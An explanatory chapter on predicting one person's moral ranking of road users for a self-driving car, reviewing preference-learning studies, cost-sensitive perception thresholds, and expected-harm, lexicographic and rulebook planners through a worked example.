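A classifier can abstain from placing an object when the evidence is weak. Ordinal regression puts the scooter rider in tier 1 with a probability of 63 per cent and the pram in tier 4 with 79 per cent, so a program that required 90 per cent would abstain on both. A nearest-neighbour program can abstain when even the closest ranked object differs greatly from the new one. Another reason to abstain is that different learners place the object in different tiers, as they do with the rider.

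The program could keep a list of unfamiliar objects that the car has passed and ask Ana about the doubtful ones when the car is parked. With four tiers and an "equally important" button, she could place a scooter rider by answering at most three questions instead of comparing it with all six objects. The first question would be about the adult, the second about either the child or a member of tier 3, and the third, if necessary, about the cone. Until she answers, the car needs a provisional place for the object, and the higher of the candidate tiers is probably the safer choice when one of them contains people.

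None of these warning signs would flag the guide dog, because all the learners make the same prediction about it and its nearest neighbour is only 0.2 away. Nobody measured the feature that might change Ana's mind, so the classifier's confidence doesn't take it into account. A program could address this by asking her about every new kind of object the car can recognise, however confident the classifier is. This would take more of Ana's time, but at ten seconds each, three questions about a guide dog take only 30 seconds.

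### When the car mistakes one object for another

So far the features have been correct. On the road they come from the car's perception system. If that system labels a child as a cone, the car will give the child a cone's priority, even if the ranking is perfect.

The designers of the perception system also decide which objects it can report. Many researchers train and test networks on Cityscapes, a collection of street images from 50 European cities. The nineteen classes in its standard test include no animal, so a network limited to those classes could never report a dog to Ana's car. In *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules*, Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019) point out more generally that the choice of classes and training data determines what such a system can "see".

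#### Unequal costs of error

A neural network usually returns a probability for each class, and a separate rule uses these to choose a label. The standard rule picks the most probable class. *What Should AI See?* (Chan, Dardashti and colleagues, 2022) shows that this treats every mistake as equally bad, and compares it with a rule that gives each mistake its own penalty. Like the expected-harm rule, the second rule weights each penalty by the probability of the mistake and picks the label with the lowest total.

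In their example, the network gives a 60 per cent probability to "street" and 40 per cent to "dog", and mistaking a dog for the street is twice as bad as the reverse. Choosing "street" has an expected loss of 2 × 0.4, or 0.8, and choosing "dog" has one of 1 × 0.6, or 0.6. The program therefore chooses "dog", although "street" is more probable.

With only two classes, the rule comes down to a threshold. If *M* is the cost of missing the object and *F* is the cost of a false alarm, the program should report the object when its probability is above

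*F* / (*F* + *M*)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. In the dog example it is one third. If mistaking a child for a cone is a thousand times as bad as the reverse, the threshold falls to about 0.1 per cent. At that level the rule depends on the network's smallest probabilities, so a slightly overconfident network could still mistake a child for a cone.

The same arithmetic applies to the pram, because a camera often can't tell whether a pram is empty. Suppose the car estimates a 5 per cent chance that a baby is inside, and overlooking a baby is a hundred times as bad as protecting an empty pram. The threshold is then about 1 per cent, so the car should treat the pram as a child. Ana's view of empty prams would matter only if the car was at least 99 per cent sure the pram was empty.

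#### The price of missing fewer people

Lower thresholds bring more false alarms. In their 2019 paper, Chan and colleagues compared three sets of costs in the part of the image where the road usually lies. They made up the "altruistic" costs to protect everybody in traffic and the "egoistic" costs to favour the passenger's safety and comfort. Recall is how much of what is really a person gets the label "person", and precision is how much of what gets that label is correct.

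| Costs | Recall for people | Precision for people |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 99.81% | 41.12% |
| Equal | 94.98% | 89.87% |
| Egoistic | 70.07% | 93.88% |

With the altruistic costs, the network missed almost no people, but more than half of the objects it labelled as people were something else. A car that braked for all of these objects would be unpleasant to ride in and might be dangerous to drive behind.

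For the 2022 paper, the researchers used an online survey of the public to set the penalty for each kind of mistake. The 520 respondents gave 5,045 answers about street scenes in which one object was highlighted. They rated how bad it would be to mistake that object for each of five other kinds of object, on a scale from 1 to a million, where 1 meant as bad as mistaking a car for a bus. The survey randomly assigned each person to imagine being a passenger in the self-driving car or somebody outside it. On average, people who imagined being passengers rated mistaking a human for a drivable surface at about 55,000, while those who imagined being outside rated it at about 320,000.

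The researchers then used these costs in a network and counted the people it missed within 46.5 metres, which they took as the braking distance at 50 kilometres per hour. It missed 745 people with equal costs and 534 with the passengers' costs, while precision for humans fell only from 88.2 to 85.0 per cent. That looks like a good trade-off, at least for one camera system, but a real car also has radar and other sensors that might detect some of the people the camera misses.

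The costs from people who imagined being outside the car worked less well, with 607 overlooked, although these people had rated missing a human as far worse. They had also given higher costs to the opposite mistake, and only the relation between the costs affects the label, so a high number from a respondent doesn't necessarily make the car more careful. Many respondents also found the task hard. The average difficulty rating was 3.04 on a scale where 3 meant "challenging", and some said they struggled with the sliders.

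The threshold depends on how much worse one mistake is than another, which can't be worked out from Ana's ranking because a ranking only gives an order. If she had to put numbers on these differences herself, she would face the same unfamiliar task as the people in the survey, and her errors would affect everybody her car passed.

### A system built around one person's answers

Jaiswal's (2017) master's thesis in computer science at Dalhousie University, *Autonomous Cars*, proposes the closest thing to a complete system of this kind. The car's owner chooses between scenarios, and a program turns the choices into a priority list. In an accident, the sensors detect the objects, a classifier assigns each one to a category, and the car looks up the category's priority and acts on it. An owner who doesn't want to use her own ethics gets a default list. Jaiswal also uses the choice between the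 two lists to decide who is responsible for a crash.

This covers all five steps in outline, but its classifier has a narrower role than Ana's. It assigns each object to a category on the list, whose priority the owner's answers have already set. It might recognise a guide dog as a dog, but it doesn't learn from the owner's ranking where to place a kind of object the owner never considered.

Jaiswal tested several learners on this task, including decision trees and a random forest, which combines the votes of many trees. Jaiswal then implemented a program to generate the priority list and reported that the resulting actions agreed with the user's ethics. Agreement with the list is a useful check that the program works as designed. Testing whether it had learned the user's priorities would require having it place objects that were not on the list and asking her whether she agreed.

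## How accurately one person's choices have been predicted

Jaiswal checked a program only against its own priority list. A harder test is to predict answers that weren't used to build the model. Several research groups have tried this for individual people, though none used a mix like Ana's of people, animals and things. Most used dilemmas from the Moral Machine, and one group asked who should get the only life jacket on a crashing plane. Most of the reported accuracies are between about 60 and 90 per cent, but we can't compare them directly because the questions differed so much in difficulty.

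### A separate model for every visitor

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu and colleagues fitted a separate model to each of 1,303,778 Moral Machine visitors, then averaged the models. Each model has 23 weights. Twenty apply to the number of each type of character in a group, and the other three apply to the group's total size, whether it is in the car or on the road, and whether it is crossing legally. A group's value is the weighted sum of these features. A formula much like Bradley–Terry converts the difference between two groups' values into the probability that the visitor chooses one over the other.

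The average visitor gave about 14 answers, which is too few to determine 23 weights. With so many weights, a model could usually reproduce even random answers, so a perfect fit would be no evidence that it had captured someone's priorities.

The researchers didn't test these models on answers held back from the same visitors. They first checked the learning step on 20 simulated voters whose true weights they knew. In each test, the voters' models jointly chose one of five options. The learned weights produced the same winner as the true weights 84.3 per cent of the time with 30 answers per voter, and 92.4 per cent with 100. Errors about individual voters can cancel out in a joint decision, so these figures don't show how well a model predicts one voter.

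With the real data, the averaged model's decisions matched the result of a vote among the individual models in 98.2 per cent of choices between two options and 95.1 per cent of choices between ten. This is good evidence that averaging loses little information, but the match could be just as close if the individual models were wrong about the visitors they modelled.

Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 answers may not be enough to model one person accurately. They cite a later project by Lee and colleagues, in which people involved with a food charity in Pittsburgh chose which organisations should receive donations. Many participants answered up to 100 questions, and the models of those participants predicted roughly 90 per cent of their choices. The participants knew the subject well, which may have made their answers more consistent than most people's answers about car crashes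 would be.

### Filling the gaps with other people's answers

If Ana won't answer 100 questions, a program can start from other people's answers. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim et al., 2018) uses a hierarchical Bayesian model, which treats each person's weights as variations on a group's average. The program uses everyone's answers to estimate the average weights, how much people differ from them, and each person's own weights.

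Suppose that people on average put the deer 1 point above the parked car on the Bradley–Terry scale. Before Ana answers any questions, the program predicts a 73 per cent chance that she will spare the deer. She then spares the car twice. Her answers alone would imply an infinite gap in the car's favour, but the hierarchical model estimates a gap that makes her answers likely without being too far from the average. How strongly the average limits the gap depends on the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's gaps are spread. The table shows the predicted chance that Ana spares the deer next time, using the most probable gap.

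| Ana's answers so far | Standard deviation of 1 | Standard deviation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 73% |
| Spared the car twice | 50% | 66% |
| Spared the car ten times | 22% | 46% |

The program learns quickly from Ana's answers when people differ a lot, but when most people agree, it treats her first few unusual answers as probable mistakes.

The model also learns which opinions are correlated. Suppose people put a horse 1.5 points above the parked car on average, and their opinions about the horse and the deer each have a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.8. Ana's two answers lower her estimated gap for the deer by 1 point, so the program lowers her gap for the horse by 0.8. Her predicted chance of sparing the horse over the car falls from 82 to 67 per cent, although she has never answered a question about a horse.

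Kim and colleagues tested their hierarchical model on groups of 4 to 128 people drawn from 10,000 Moral Machine visitors. They trained it on each person's first eight answers and used it to predict the other five. They compared it with two models that gave everyone the same weights and one that learned each person's weights separately. The hierarchical model became more accurate as the group grew, but the model that learned weights separately didn't, because it couldn't use other people's answers. The paper reports the accuracies only in a graph, which shows the direction of the result more clearly than its size.

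Among 1,727 American visitors, response times were longer for dilemmas where the model gave each option a probability near 50 per cent. This suggests that the model's probabilities reflect how hard a person finds a dilemma.

Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, applied the same kind of model to a virtual-reality driving study and reported 82 per cent accuracy. In that study, 201 people each made 24 test choices. The victims were male figures of different ages, in varying numbers, and sometimes the participant.

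Sivill questions the assumption that people's weights follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, in which values far from the average are extremely rare. If real opinions include more outliers than that, the model will pull its estimates for unusual people too far towards the group. This is a problem for a car meant to follow one person's ranking, because the main reason to ask her is to learn her unusual preferences.

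### Learning an order of features

People sometimes describe their priorities as an order of reasons, as in "women and children first". In *Learning Individual and Collective Priorities over Moral Dilemmas*, Mohsin, Kang and colleagues tried to learn such an order for each of 673 people. The participants decided who should get a life jacket based on seven features: age, gender, health, income, number of dependents, chance of survival without the jacket, and how much the jacket would improve that chance. Each person ranked the candidates in 17 scenarios, which gave 30 pairwise comparisons.

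The model is a strict priority rule applied to features instead of objects. Suppose someone puts age first and dependents second. If a man with three dependents and a woman with two are both middle-aged, the rule gives the jacket to the man without using gender or health.

The researchers compared this model with four others, each trained separately for every person. To measure accuracy on new answers, they repeatedly trained on four fifths of a person's comparisons and predicted the rest.

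| Model | Accuracy on training answers | Accuracy on new answers |
|---|---|---|
| Order of features | 78% | 62% |
| Logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum | 79% | 64% |
| Decision tree | 82% | 64% |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 84% | 65% |
| Neural network with two hidden layers | 90% | 64% |

Mohsin and colleagues correctly conclude that an order of features predicts choices about as well as more complex models do. But none of the models did very well, since a coin toss would score 50 per cent. With about 24 training answers per person, we can't tell whether people follow an order of features or the other models had too little data to show an advantage.

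The researchers searched every possible order of the features for each person and found one that matched, on average, 79.8 per cent of that person's comparisons. They take this as a sign that people may think in terms of such an order. But seven features can appear in 5,040 orders, and each feature can count in either direction, which makes 645,120 possible rules. With that many rules, at least one would match well over half of 30 random answers.

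The participants also rated each feature's importance from 0 to 10. When the researchers ordered the features by these ratings and chose the best direction for each, the resulting orders matched 65.2 per cent of the comparisons. The researchers consider this much worse than 79.8 per cent and recommend learning from choices instead. However, it is fairer to compare it with the 62 per cent that the learned orders matched on new answers. Asking people directly seems to have worked about as well as learning from two dozen choices, although the ratings had a small advantage because the researchers chose the directions using the same comparisons.

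### Describing one's views in a conversation

Ana could also explain her views in her own words. In a study by Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, nine people at the University of Waterloo discussed Moral Machine dilemmas with GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI. The conversation had several stages:

1. The system picked a few dilemmas that differed widely, and the participant explained in one to three sentences what the car should do in each.
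2. The language model guessed which features the participant was using and suggested others to consider.
3. The participant corrected the guess and could revise the earlier explanations.
4. The system asked about dilemmas where it was least sure of the participant's answer.

The language model then received the conversation and a text description of a new dilemma, and predicted the participant's choice. A baseline version received only the explanations from the first stage. Participants also answered 50 more dilemmas, and the researchers used 30 of these to train neural networks and the other 20 to test every system.

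| System | Information about the participants | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline language model | first explanations | 53% |
| Full conversation | whole conversation | 65% |
| Individual network, listed features | 30 answers from one person | 79% |
| Pooled network, listed features | 270 answers from all nine people | 77% |
| Individual network, images | 30 answers from one person | 67% |
| Pooled network, images | 270 answers from all nine people | 77% |

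The full conversation beat the baseline by 12 percentage points, though with only nine people the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 4 to 27 points. All four networks did better than the full conversation once they had 30 answers per person. A graph caption in the paper describes the conversation system as consistently better than the others, but the reported averages contradict this.

The conversation also took longer, about 18 minutes on average. Participants answered all 50 dilemmas in about 12 minutes, so 30 answers would have taken around 7. A newer language model might extract more information from the same conversation. For now, these results suggest that Ana should answer dilemmas rather than have the conversation, at least if the designer already knows which features to list.

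Pooling the participants' answers raised accuracy from 67 to 77 per cent when the networks had to learn from images, but made little difference when they were given a list of features. The nine participants agreed fairly often, so one person's answers predicted another's reasonably well.

Pooling worked badly in the researchers' other study, where 21 people judged whether a computer character picking apples near its neighbours' orchards was behaving respectfully. Participants disagreed more in this study. On a measure where guessing scores 50 per cent, the pooled network scored 48 per cent, the individual networks 59, and the conversation system 68. For Ana, other people's answers would probably help the program with the child and the cone but could mislead it about the parked car and the deer.

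### Extracting rules that a person can read

Ana can't learn from a network with 79 per cent accuracy why it predicts that she will spare the deer. *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion* (Awad, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) uses inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. Awad and colleagues used 16 Moral Machine dilemmas as examples and treated the majority's choice in each as correct. About 1,200 people had answered at least some of the dilemmas.

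In one dilemma, the car can continue and kill two men who are crossing legally, or swerve and kill a woman who is crossing illegally. The majority chose to swerve. The program gives each option separate numbers for people, women, adults, law-abiding pedestrians, men and young people, with positive numbers for those it spares and negative ones for those it kills. Sparing someone who is crossing illegally lowers the number for law-abiding pedestrians. The program then subtracts the rejected option's numbers from the chosen option's. For swerving, the differences are +1 for people, −2 for women, +1 for adults, +3 for law-abiding pedestrians and +4 for men.

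A rule consists of minimum values for these differences. The program starts with minimums so low that any option would pass, then raises them until no rejected option passes. If the rule now excludes some of the majority's choices, the program makes another rule to cover them. An option counts as preferable if it passes at least one rule.

The search produced two rules. Under both, the preferred option can be at most 2 behind the other option on legality and 1 behind on young people. One rule also requires it to be at most 3 behind on women, and the other requires it to be at least 2 ahead on men. Awad and colleagues summarise the policy as sparing those who cross legally over those who don't.

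The majority had spared the law-abiding pedestrians in all 16 dilemmas, so the condition on legality alone would have been enough. Someone reading the two rules might conclude that gender mattered to the public, but the gender conditions came only from the way the program searched. Readable rules can therefore mislead, although a reader can find and question the unnecessary parts.

This method learned its rules from a group's majority choices. The rules fit all 16 choices by design, so that fit doesn't show how well they would predict any one respondent's choices. A program could run the same search on Ana's answers, but the search must fit every example, so one mistaken answer could add a rule she doesn't hold. If she answered the same question differently on two days, no rule could fit both answers.

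Rules like these compare two objects directly, so they can also reproduce a cycle, which scores can't do. For the three objects in Ana's cycle, two rules based on mass and life would be enough:

- spare the heavier object if it is between 3 and 25 times as heavy as the other;
- spare a living thing over a lifeless one that is at least 75 times as heavy.

With the masses used earlier, these rules put the deer above the dog, the parked car above the deer, and the dog above the parked car. They match all three of Ana's answers, but she would surely say they have nothing to do with her reasons.

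### Two raters and one shared model

*The Ethical Decision Head*, published in August 2026, reports accuracies of 42.5 and 90.3 per cent, but neither measures how well a model predicts one person's choices. The researchers wrote 200 collision scenarios in which the car could keep its course or swerve left or right. Two people without training in ethics compared pairs of simulated outcomes, and their combined answers trained one scoring model. A separate program then learned to choose actions that this model scored highly.

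The 42.5 per cent is the share of 40 test scenarios in which that program took the action a written codebook marked as correct, which was always the one with the fewest pedestrian casualties. When the researchers removed the human feedback and trained the program directly on a reward they had designed, agreement with the codebook rose as high as 90.3 per cent. If the two raters disagreed with the codebook, a program that had learned their views perfectly would get a low score.

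The researchers believe this is what happened, because their program often sacrificed the car's occupants where the codebook called for minimising casualties. But the program also never swerved left, though it did swerve right. A preference for self-sacrifice wouldn't obviously make it treat left and right differently, so a fault in training may explain part of the result. The codebook's answer was left in half of the 200 scenarios, so a program that always swerved left would have scored about 50 per cent. The researchers could test whether the method learns personal views by training a separate model for each rater and testing it on that rater's other choices.

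### How to read an accuracy figure

A coin toss predicts a choice between two options correctly half the time, but a better baseline for a personal model is a model of what people in general choose. In the driving study by Blair and colleagues, individual networks using listed features were 79 per cent accurate and the pooled network was 77 per cent accurate, so modelling each person separately added at most a couple of percentage points.

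Accuracy also depends on how many of the questions are easy. In the earlier example, Ana gives her usual answer 99 per cent of the time on nine easy pairs and 86 per cent of the time on six close ones. A program that predicts her usual answer on the easy pairs and guesses at random on the rest would be right about 79 per cent of the time. A program that predicts her usual answer on every pair would be right about 94 per cent of the time, and no program could do better unless it could predict when she would depart from her usual answer.

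What a model learns about Ana's close choices can therefore only move its score between 79 and 94 per cent. A score of 85 per cent would mean that the model was right on only about 64 per cent of the close pairs. If the test contained only close pairs, the range would be 50 to 86 per cent. So the 62 per cent in the life-jacket study isn't necessarily a worse result than 79 per cent on Moral Machine dilemmas. The life-jacket candidates had mostly random features, so many choices may have set one advantage against another, such as youth against good health.

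To estimate the upper limit on prediction accuracy, researchers have to ask each person some questions more than once, as the kidney researchers did. If people's answers about crashes change as much as their answers about kidneys, some of the prediction errors in the crash studies come from that inconsistency, and a better model wouldn't remove them.

The number of test questions also matters, especially when predicting one person's choices. If a program correctly predicts 16 of Ana's 20 answers, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 92 per cent. Measuring it to within about 5 percentage points either way would take around 250 questions, or about 40 minutes at ten seconds each. Ana's six objects make only fifteen pairs, so she would need 23 objects to make that many different questions.

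Even then, the test would cover only the kinds of object on her list. The studies that predicted individual choices have the same limit, because their test dilemmas were new combinations of features the researchers had already chosen.

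## From a ranking to a choice of manoeuvre

If a model predicted all of Ana's answers, the car could use it to predict which of two objects she would spare when a collision with one of them was certain. On the road, the car can usually only estimate the probability of hitting each object. One manoeuvre might carry a 30 per cent risk of hitting a deer and a 2 per cent risk of hitting an adult. Ana's ranking doesn't cover these probabilities, how the damage depends on the car's speed, or cases where several objects are in danger at once.

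Speed alone can change how severe a collision is, but Ana's ranking doesn't account for it. An adult has the same place in the ranking whether the car would hit him at 10 kilometres per hour or at 50. In *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) count a crash with a pedestrian as severe when the difference in speed is above 25 kilometres per hour. For people in another car, the limit ranges from 20 for a crash into the driver's side to 38 for one from behind.

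The car can also count the people in danger, although whether numbers of victims should matter is a separate moral question.

### A dog, an adult and two rules

Suppose the car has only two possible manoeuvres. If it stays in its lane, it has a 95 per cent chance of killing a dog and endangers nobody else. If it swerves, it misses the dog but has a 5 per cent chance of killing an adult.

Under the strict priority rule, the car first compares the risk each manoeuvre poses to the adult, who ranks above the dog. Holding the lane poses no risk to the adult, so the car holds its lane. It does not consider the 95 per cent risk to the dog, and it would make the same choice if leaving the lane posed only a one-in-a-million risk to the adult.

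Under the expected-harm rule, the car needs a number for how bad each death is. Call these numbers *a* for the adult and *d* for the dog. Holding the lane has an expected harm of 0.95 × *d*, and swerving has one of 0.05 × *a*. The car holds its lane only if

0.05 × *a* > 0.95 × *d*, or *a* / *d* > 19

So the car protects the adult if his death is more than 19 times as bad as the dog's. The required ratio rises as the risk to him falls.

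| Risk to the adult if the car swerves | Strict priority | Expected harm: the car holds its lane if the adult's death is worse by a factor of more than |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | holds its lane | 19 |
| 1% | holds its lane | 95 |
| 0.1% | holds its lane | 950 |
| 1 in a million | holds its lane | 950,000 |

Strict priority seems wrong in the bottom row. Drivers impose small risks on pedestrians whenever they pass them, usually just to get somewhere, and few people would kill a dog to remove a risk that small. But under the expected-harm rule, if an adult's death is 100 times as bad as a dog's and harms add up, the car should kill one adult to save 101 dogs. Ana may reject that whatever the ratio, in which case a single number for each object doesn't describe her view.

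### Minimising risk in order of rank

Engineers have built planners on the strict rule. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) describes one that ranks road users and then chooses a path that reduces collision risk in descending order of rank. It cites a 2020 paper by Hong Wang, Yanjun Huang and colleagues, who built this lexicographic method into a model predictive controller. This kind of controller plans a short stretch ahead, carries out the first part of the plan, and then plans again.

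In general, lexicographic optimisation solves one problem per rank. The program finds the lowest risk it can achieve for the highest-ranked road user and discards every path that exceeds it. It then finds the lowest risk for the next road user among the remaining paths, and continues until one path is left. Here is a small case with three manoeuvres:

| Manoeuvre | Risk to the adult | Risk to the dog |
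|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0% | 90% |
| Steer left | 1% | 50% |
| Steer right | 2% | 10% |

The program discards both steering manoeuvres in the first round, so the car brakes and probably kills the dog. Because estimated risks are almost never exactly equal, the lower ranks would rarely affect a decision, and a rounding error in the car's predictions could matter more than everything below the top rank.

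A designer might therefore treat differences of up to one percentage point as ties. Steering left then beats braking, because the adult's risks are tied and the dog's risk is lower. Steering right beats steering left for the same reason. But braking beats steering right, because the adult's risk is two points lower. These comparisons form a cycle, even though the car's ranking of the adult and the dog is consistent.

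A fixed cut-off avoids the cycle. If the program ignores every risk to the adult below 1.5 per cent, it discards steering right and then chooses steering left. However, it then treats similar risks very differently, ignoring a 1.4 per cent risk to the adult but putting a 1.6 per cent risk ahead of any danger to the dog.

Li and Okhrin took the other approach and combined the probability of a collision with the severity of the harm. They trained a driving program in simulation on 1,300 recorded traffic scenes and tested it on 75 new ones. Under the strictest limit on risk, the average risk to other road users was 0.07 on their measure, compared with 0.40 for a program trained without a penalty for risk. A "selfish" version that counted only the car's own risk reached 0.10, so most of the reduction didn't depend on counting the risk to others. The test scenes were ordinary traffic, so the results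 are weak evidence about choices in an unavoidable collision.

Their risk measure builds on *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), which combines five principles: low overall risk, priority for the worst-off, equal treatment of people, responsibility, and a maximum acceptable risk. Equal treatment conflicts with any ranking that puts one person above another, as Ana's does with the child and the adult. The risk figures may also depend on whose perspective the program takes, since *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) finds that risk calculated from other road users' perspectives generally differs from risk calculated from the car's.

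### Why choice scores can't serve as harm values

Ana's Bradley–Terry scores can't be used directly as the harm values in the expected-harm rule. With Newman's prior, the adult scores 0.9 and the dog scores −0.3, which would make killing the dog a benefit. Adding 10 to every score removes the minus sign without changing any prediction, but the adult's death is then only 1.12 times as bad as the dog's.

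The odds of Ana's choices don't change when the program adds a constant, but they are too low to protect the adult. A gap of 1.2 points gives odds of 3.3 to 1 for sparing the adult, and the weaker prior gives 5.5 to 1. Both are far below 19, so the car would swerve and risk killing the adult, even though Ana has never chosen a dog over an adult.

More answers wouldn't solve the problem, because the odds measure how reliably she chooses. If she spared the adult in 94 of 100 repetitions, the odds would be about 16 to 1 and the car would swerve. If she spared him in 96, the odds would be 24 to 1 and the car would hold its lane, so two accidental answers would reverse the decision. If she never made a mistake, the odds would be infinite and the car would in effect follow strict priority.

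Time pressure could have the same effect, even though hurrying people doesn't make an adult's death less bad. Time pressure roughly halved the range of values in the Osnabrück experiment. If it also halved a gap here, odds of 25 to 1 would become 5 to 1.

### Questions that would measure the difference

To learn how much worse Ana considers one loss than another, the program needs her answers to questions about risk. One question could be whether the car should certainly kill a dog or take a 1-in-100 risk of killing an adult. The program would then vary the risk until she finds the two options equally bad. If she does at 1 in 2,000, an adult's death counts 2,000 times as much as a dog's under the expected-harm rule.

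Her choices can bound the ratio, so she doesn't have to name it herself. If she protects the adult from a risk of 1 in 1,000 but accepts a risk of 1 in 10,000, the ratio lies between 1,000 and 10,000. That range is enough for the case above, which depends only on whether the ratio exceeds 19.

If a program starts with a range from 1 to a million and halves it on a log scale after each answer, six questions narrow the ratio to within a factor of about 1.25. Ana's four tiers have three gaps between them, so she would answer 18 questions, which would take three minutes at ten seconds each. The last few questions for each gap would be close calls, so her answers to them would be unstable and the real precision would be lower.

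Other questions could cover injuries. Ana might choose between a dog's death and an adult's broken leg, or between a certain broken leg and a small risk of death. A full set of questions would need several levels of injury for each kind of object, and the designer would have to decide how many to ask about.

The program can also test whether the expected-harm rule fits her judgements by dividing both probabilities in the original case by ten, which gives a 9.5 per cent risk to the dog and a 0.5 per cent risk to the adult. The ratio is still 19, so under the rule her answer should stay the same. If it reliably changes, no pair of harm values can reproduce both answers. If she protects the adult however small the risk becomes, she may hold a strict priority, or she may find it hard to imagine the difference between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million.

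### Ethical Valence Theory

Evans and colleagues combine a ranking with injury estimates without needing such ratios. In their Ethical Valence Theory, every road user has a claim not to be harmed, which is stronger the worse the injury would be. Every road user also has a valence, a class that reflects how acceptable society finds it to protect that kind of person. Their sample hierarchy has six classes, from highest to lowest: young pedestrians, old pedestrians, young passengers, old passengers, adult pedestrians and adult passengers.

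The program calculates harm by multiplying the change in a person's speed during the crash by a factor for physical vulnerability. A companion paper, *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles*, introduced this measure. The program then averages the harm over the places where the car might end up. In the worked example, a manoeuvre usually has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding and a 10 per cent chance of taking the car onto each neighbouring path.

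A setting called a moral profile determines whose expected harm the car minimises:

- Under *risk-averse altruism*, the car protects the road user in the highest class, unless this puts its own passengers at severe risk.
- Under *threshold egoism*, the car protects its passengers, unless this puts somebody in a higher class at severe risk.

In the example, the self-driving car can hit an oncoming car, a young pedestrian or a wall. The pedestrian has the highest valence, followed by the people in the oncoming car and then the self-driving car's passengers. The table shows expected harm at two speeds.

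| Car hits | Passengers at 54 km/h | Pedestrian at 54 km/h | Passengers at 27 km/h | Pedestrian at 27 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other car | 7.02 | 1.57 | 4.08 | 0.56 |
| Pedestrian | 2.46 | 12.57 | 1.12 | 4.51 |
| Wall | 12.64 | 1.57 | 4.86 | 0.56 |

Hitting the pedestrian wouldn't hurt the passengers, but the manoeuvre has a 10 per cent chance of ending in each of the other two collisions. Those collisions have harms of 8.77 and 15.80, so the passengers' expected harm is 0.1 × 8.77 + 0.1 × 15.80, or 2.46.

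At 27 kilometres per hour, hitting either the pedestrian or the wall stays below the severity limits. The altruistic car hits the wall and the egoistic car hits the pedestrian, as their names suggest. At 54 kilometres per hour, every collision is severe and both profiles' exceptions apply. The altruistic car protects its passengers by hitting the young pedestrian, while the egoistic car hits the wall. In the most dangerous crashes, an owner who chose a profile by its name could get the opposite of what she wanted.

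The reversal happens because the car minimises one party's harm at a time and switches to the other party's when it crosses a limit. The theory therefore doesn't require a judgement of how many times worse one person's injury is than another's. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the switch may seem extreme and that many compromises between the two parties are possible. They chose the success probabilities by hand and assumed that the car knows everyone's exact position.

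Ana's tiers could serve as the valence classes, but the harm calculation would need extending because it counts only harm to people. As it stands, the car would kill the dog to spare the adult even a tiny risk, and it would have no reason to spare a dog rather than a traffic cone.

### Rulebooks

Another design ranks driving rules instead of objects. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) defines a rulebook as a finite set of rules with a pre-order, a transitive ordering in which one rule can rank above another, or two rules can be equivalent or incomparable. Each rule also has a violation score that measures how badly a path breaks it. For instance, if the car crosses one metre into the next lane, its score for "stay in lane" could be one metre.

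Unlike a ranking, a pre-order can represent the answer "I can't compare these". But it can't represent a cycle, so Ana's cycle would again become a three-way tie.

Incomparable rules can leave the car without a way to choose a manoeuvre. Xiao and colleagues report that earlier work on rulebooks listed every complete order compatible with the pre-order. If Ana couldn't compare the dog with the deer, one order would put the dog first and another would put the deer first. The gap in her ranking doesn't matter if both orders lead to the same manoeuvre, but when the car must hit one animal or the other, they lead to different manoeuvres and the car needs another way to choose between them.

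Xiao and colleagues avoid this by requiring any two rules to be comparable or equivalent. Their program first looks for a path that satisfies every rule. If there isn't one, it relaxes rules according to their priority and keeps the violations as small as possible. When a pedestrian walks into the lane, for example, the car may have to leave its lane or drive below the minimum speed to avoid a collision.

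*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) continues this line of work, with rules written in a formal language for conditions that must hold over time. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) approximates a fully ordered rulebook with a single function that is easier to optimise.

#### Adjusting the order to match people's choices

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) uses a rulebook to evaluate self-driving programs in simulation. Its 19 rules fall into groups, such as safety-critical rules, rules about staying on the correct part of the road, and rules that make the car predictable to others. The violation score for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist is based on kinetic energy, so it captures some of the information about severity that a ranking lacks.

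They summarise a drive by adding up a weight for each broken rule, equal to 2 to the power of the number of lower-priority rules. In their four-rule example, the weights are 8, 4, 1 and 1, so breaking the top rule counts for more than breaking the other three together. This reproduces strict priority when it is certain which rules the car has broken, but can fail when the planner has only probabilities. A 5 per cent chance of breaking the top rule would add 0.4 to the sum, while a 95 per cent chance of breaking the second would add 3.8. Given a choice between the two, a planner that minimised the sum would risk breaking the top rule.

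Chang and colleagues also developed a procedure for learning the order from people's preferences between paths:

1. Start with a default order of the groups and count how many of the preferences it matches.
2. Swap two groups and count again. Do this for every pair of groups.
3. Keep the swap that gives the largest improvement.
4. Repeat until no swap helps.

They tested it on an existing dataset of 92 traffic scenarios in which people had compared possible paths for a car.

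| Rulebook | Preferences matched |
|---|---|
| Default order | 80.9% |
| Default order, with tuned thresholds in the rules | 81.8% |
| Separate order for each scenario, swapping only neighbouring groups | 85.08% |
| Separate order for each scenario, swapping any groups | 85.97% |

The swaps converged after two rounds and matched as many preferences as a search through every possible order. That search covered only 24 orders, because the safety-critical group always stayed on top and only four other groups could move. The swaps also seem to have been scored on the same preferences that guided them, so the improvement of about five points probably overstates how well the new orders would predict other choices. The default order needed no training and came close to a random forest trained on the data, which matched 82.3 per cent. The median annotator agreed with the annotators' overall preference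 about 84 per cent of the time, so no rulebook could be expected to match everybody.

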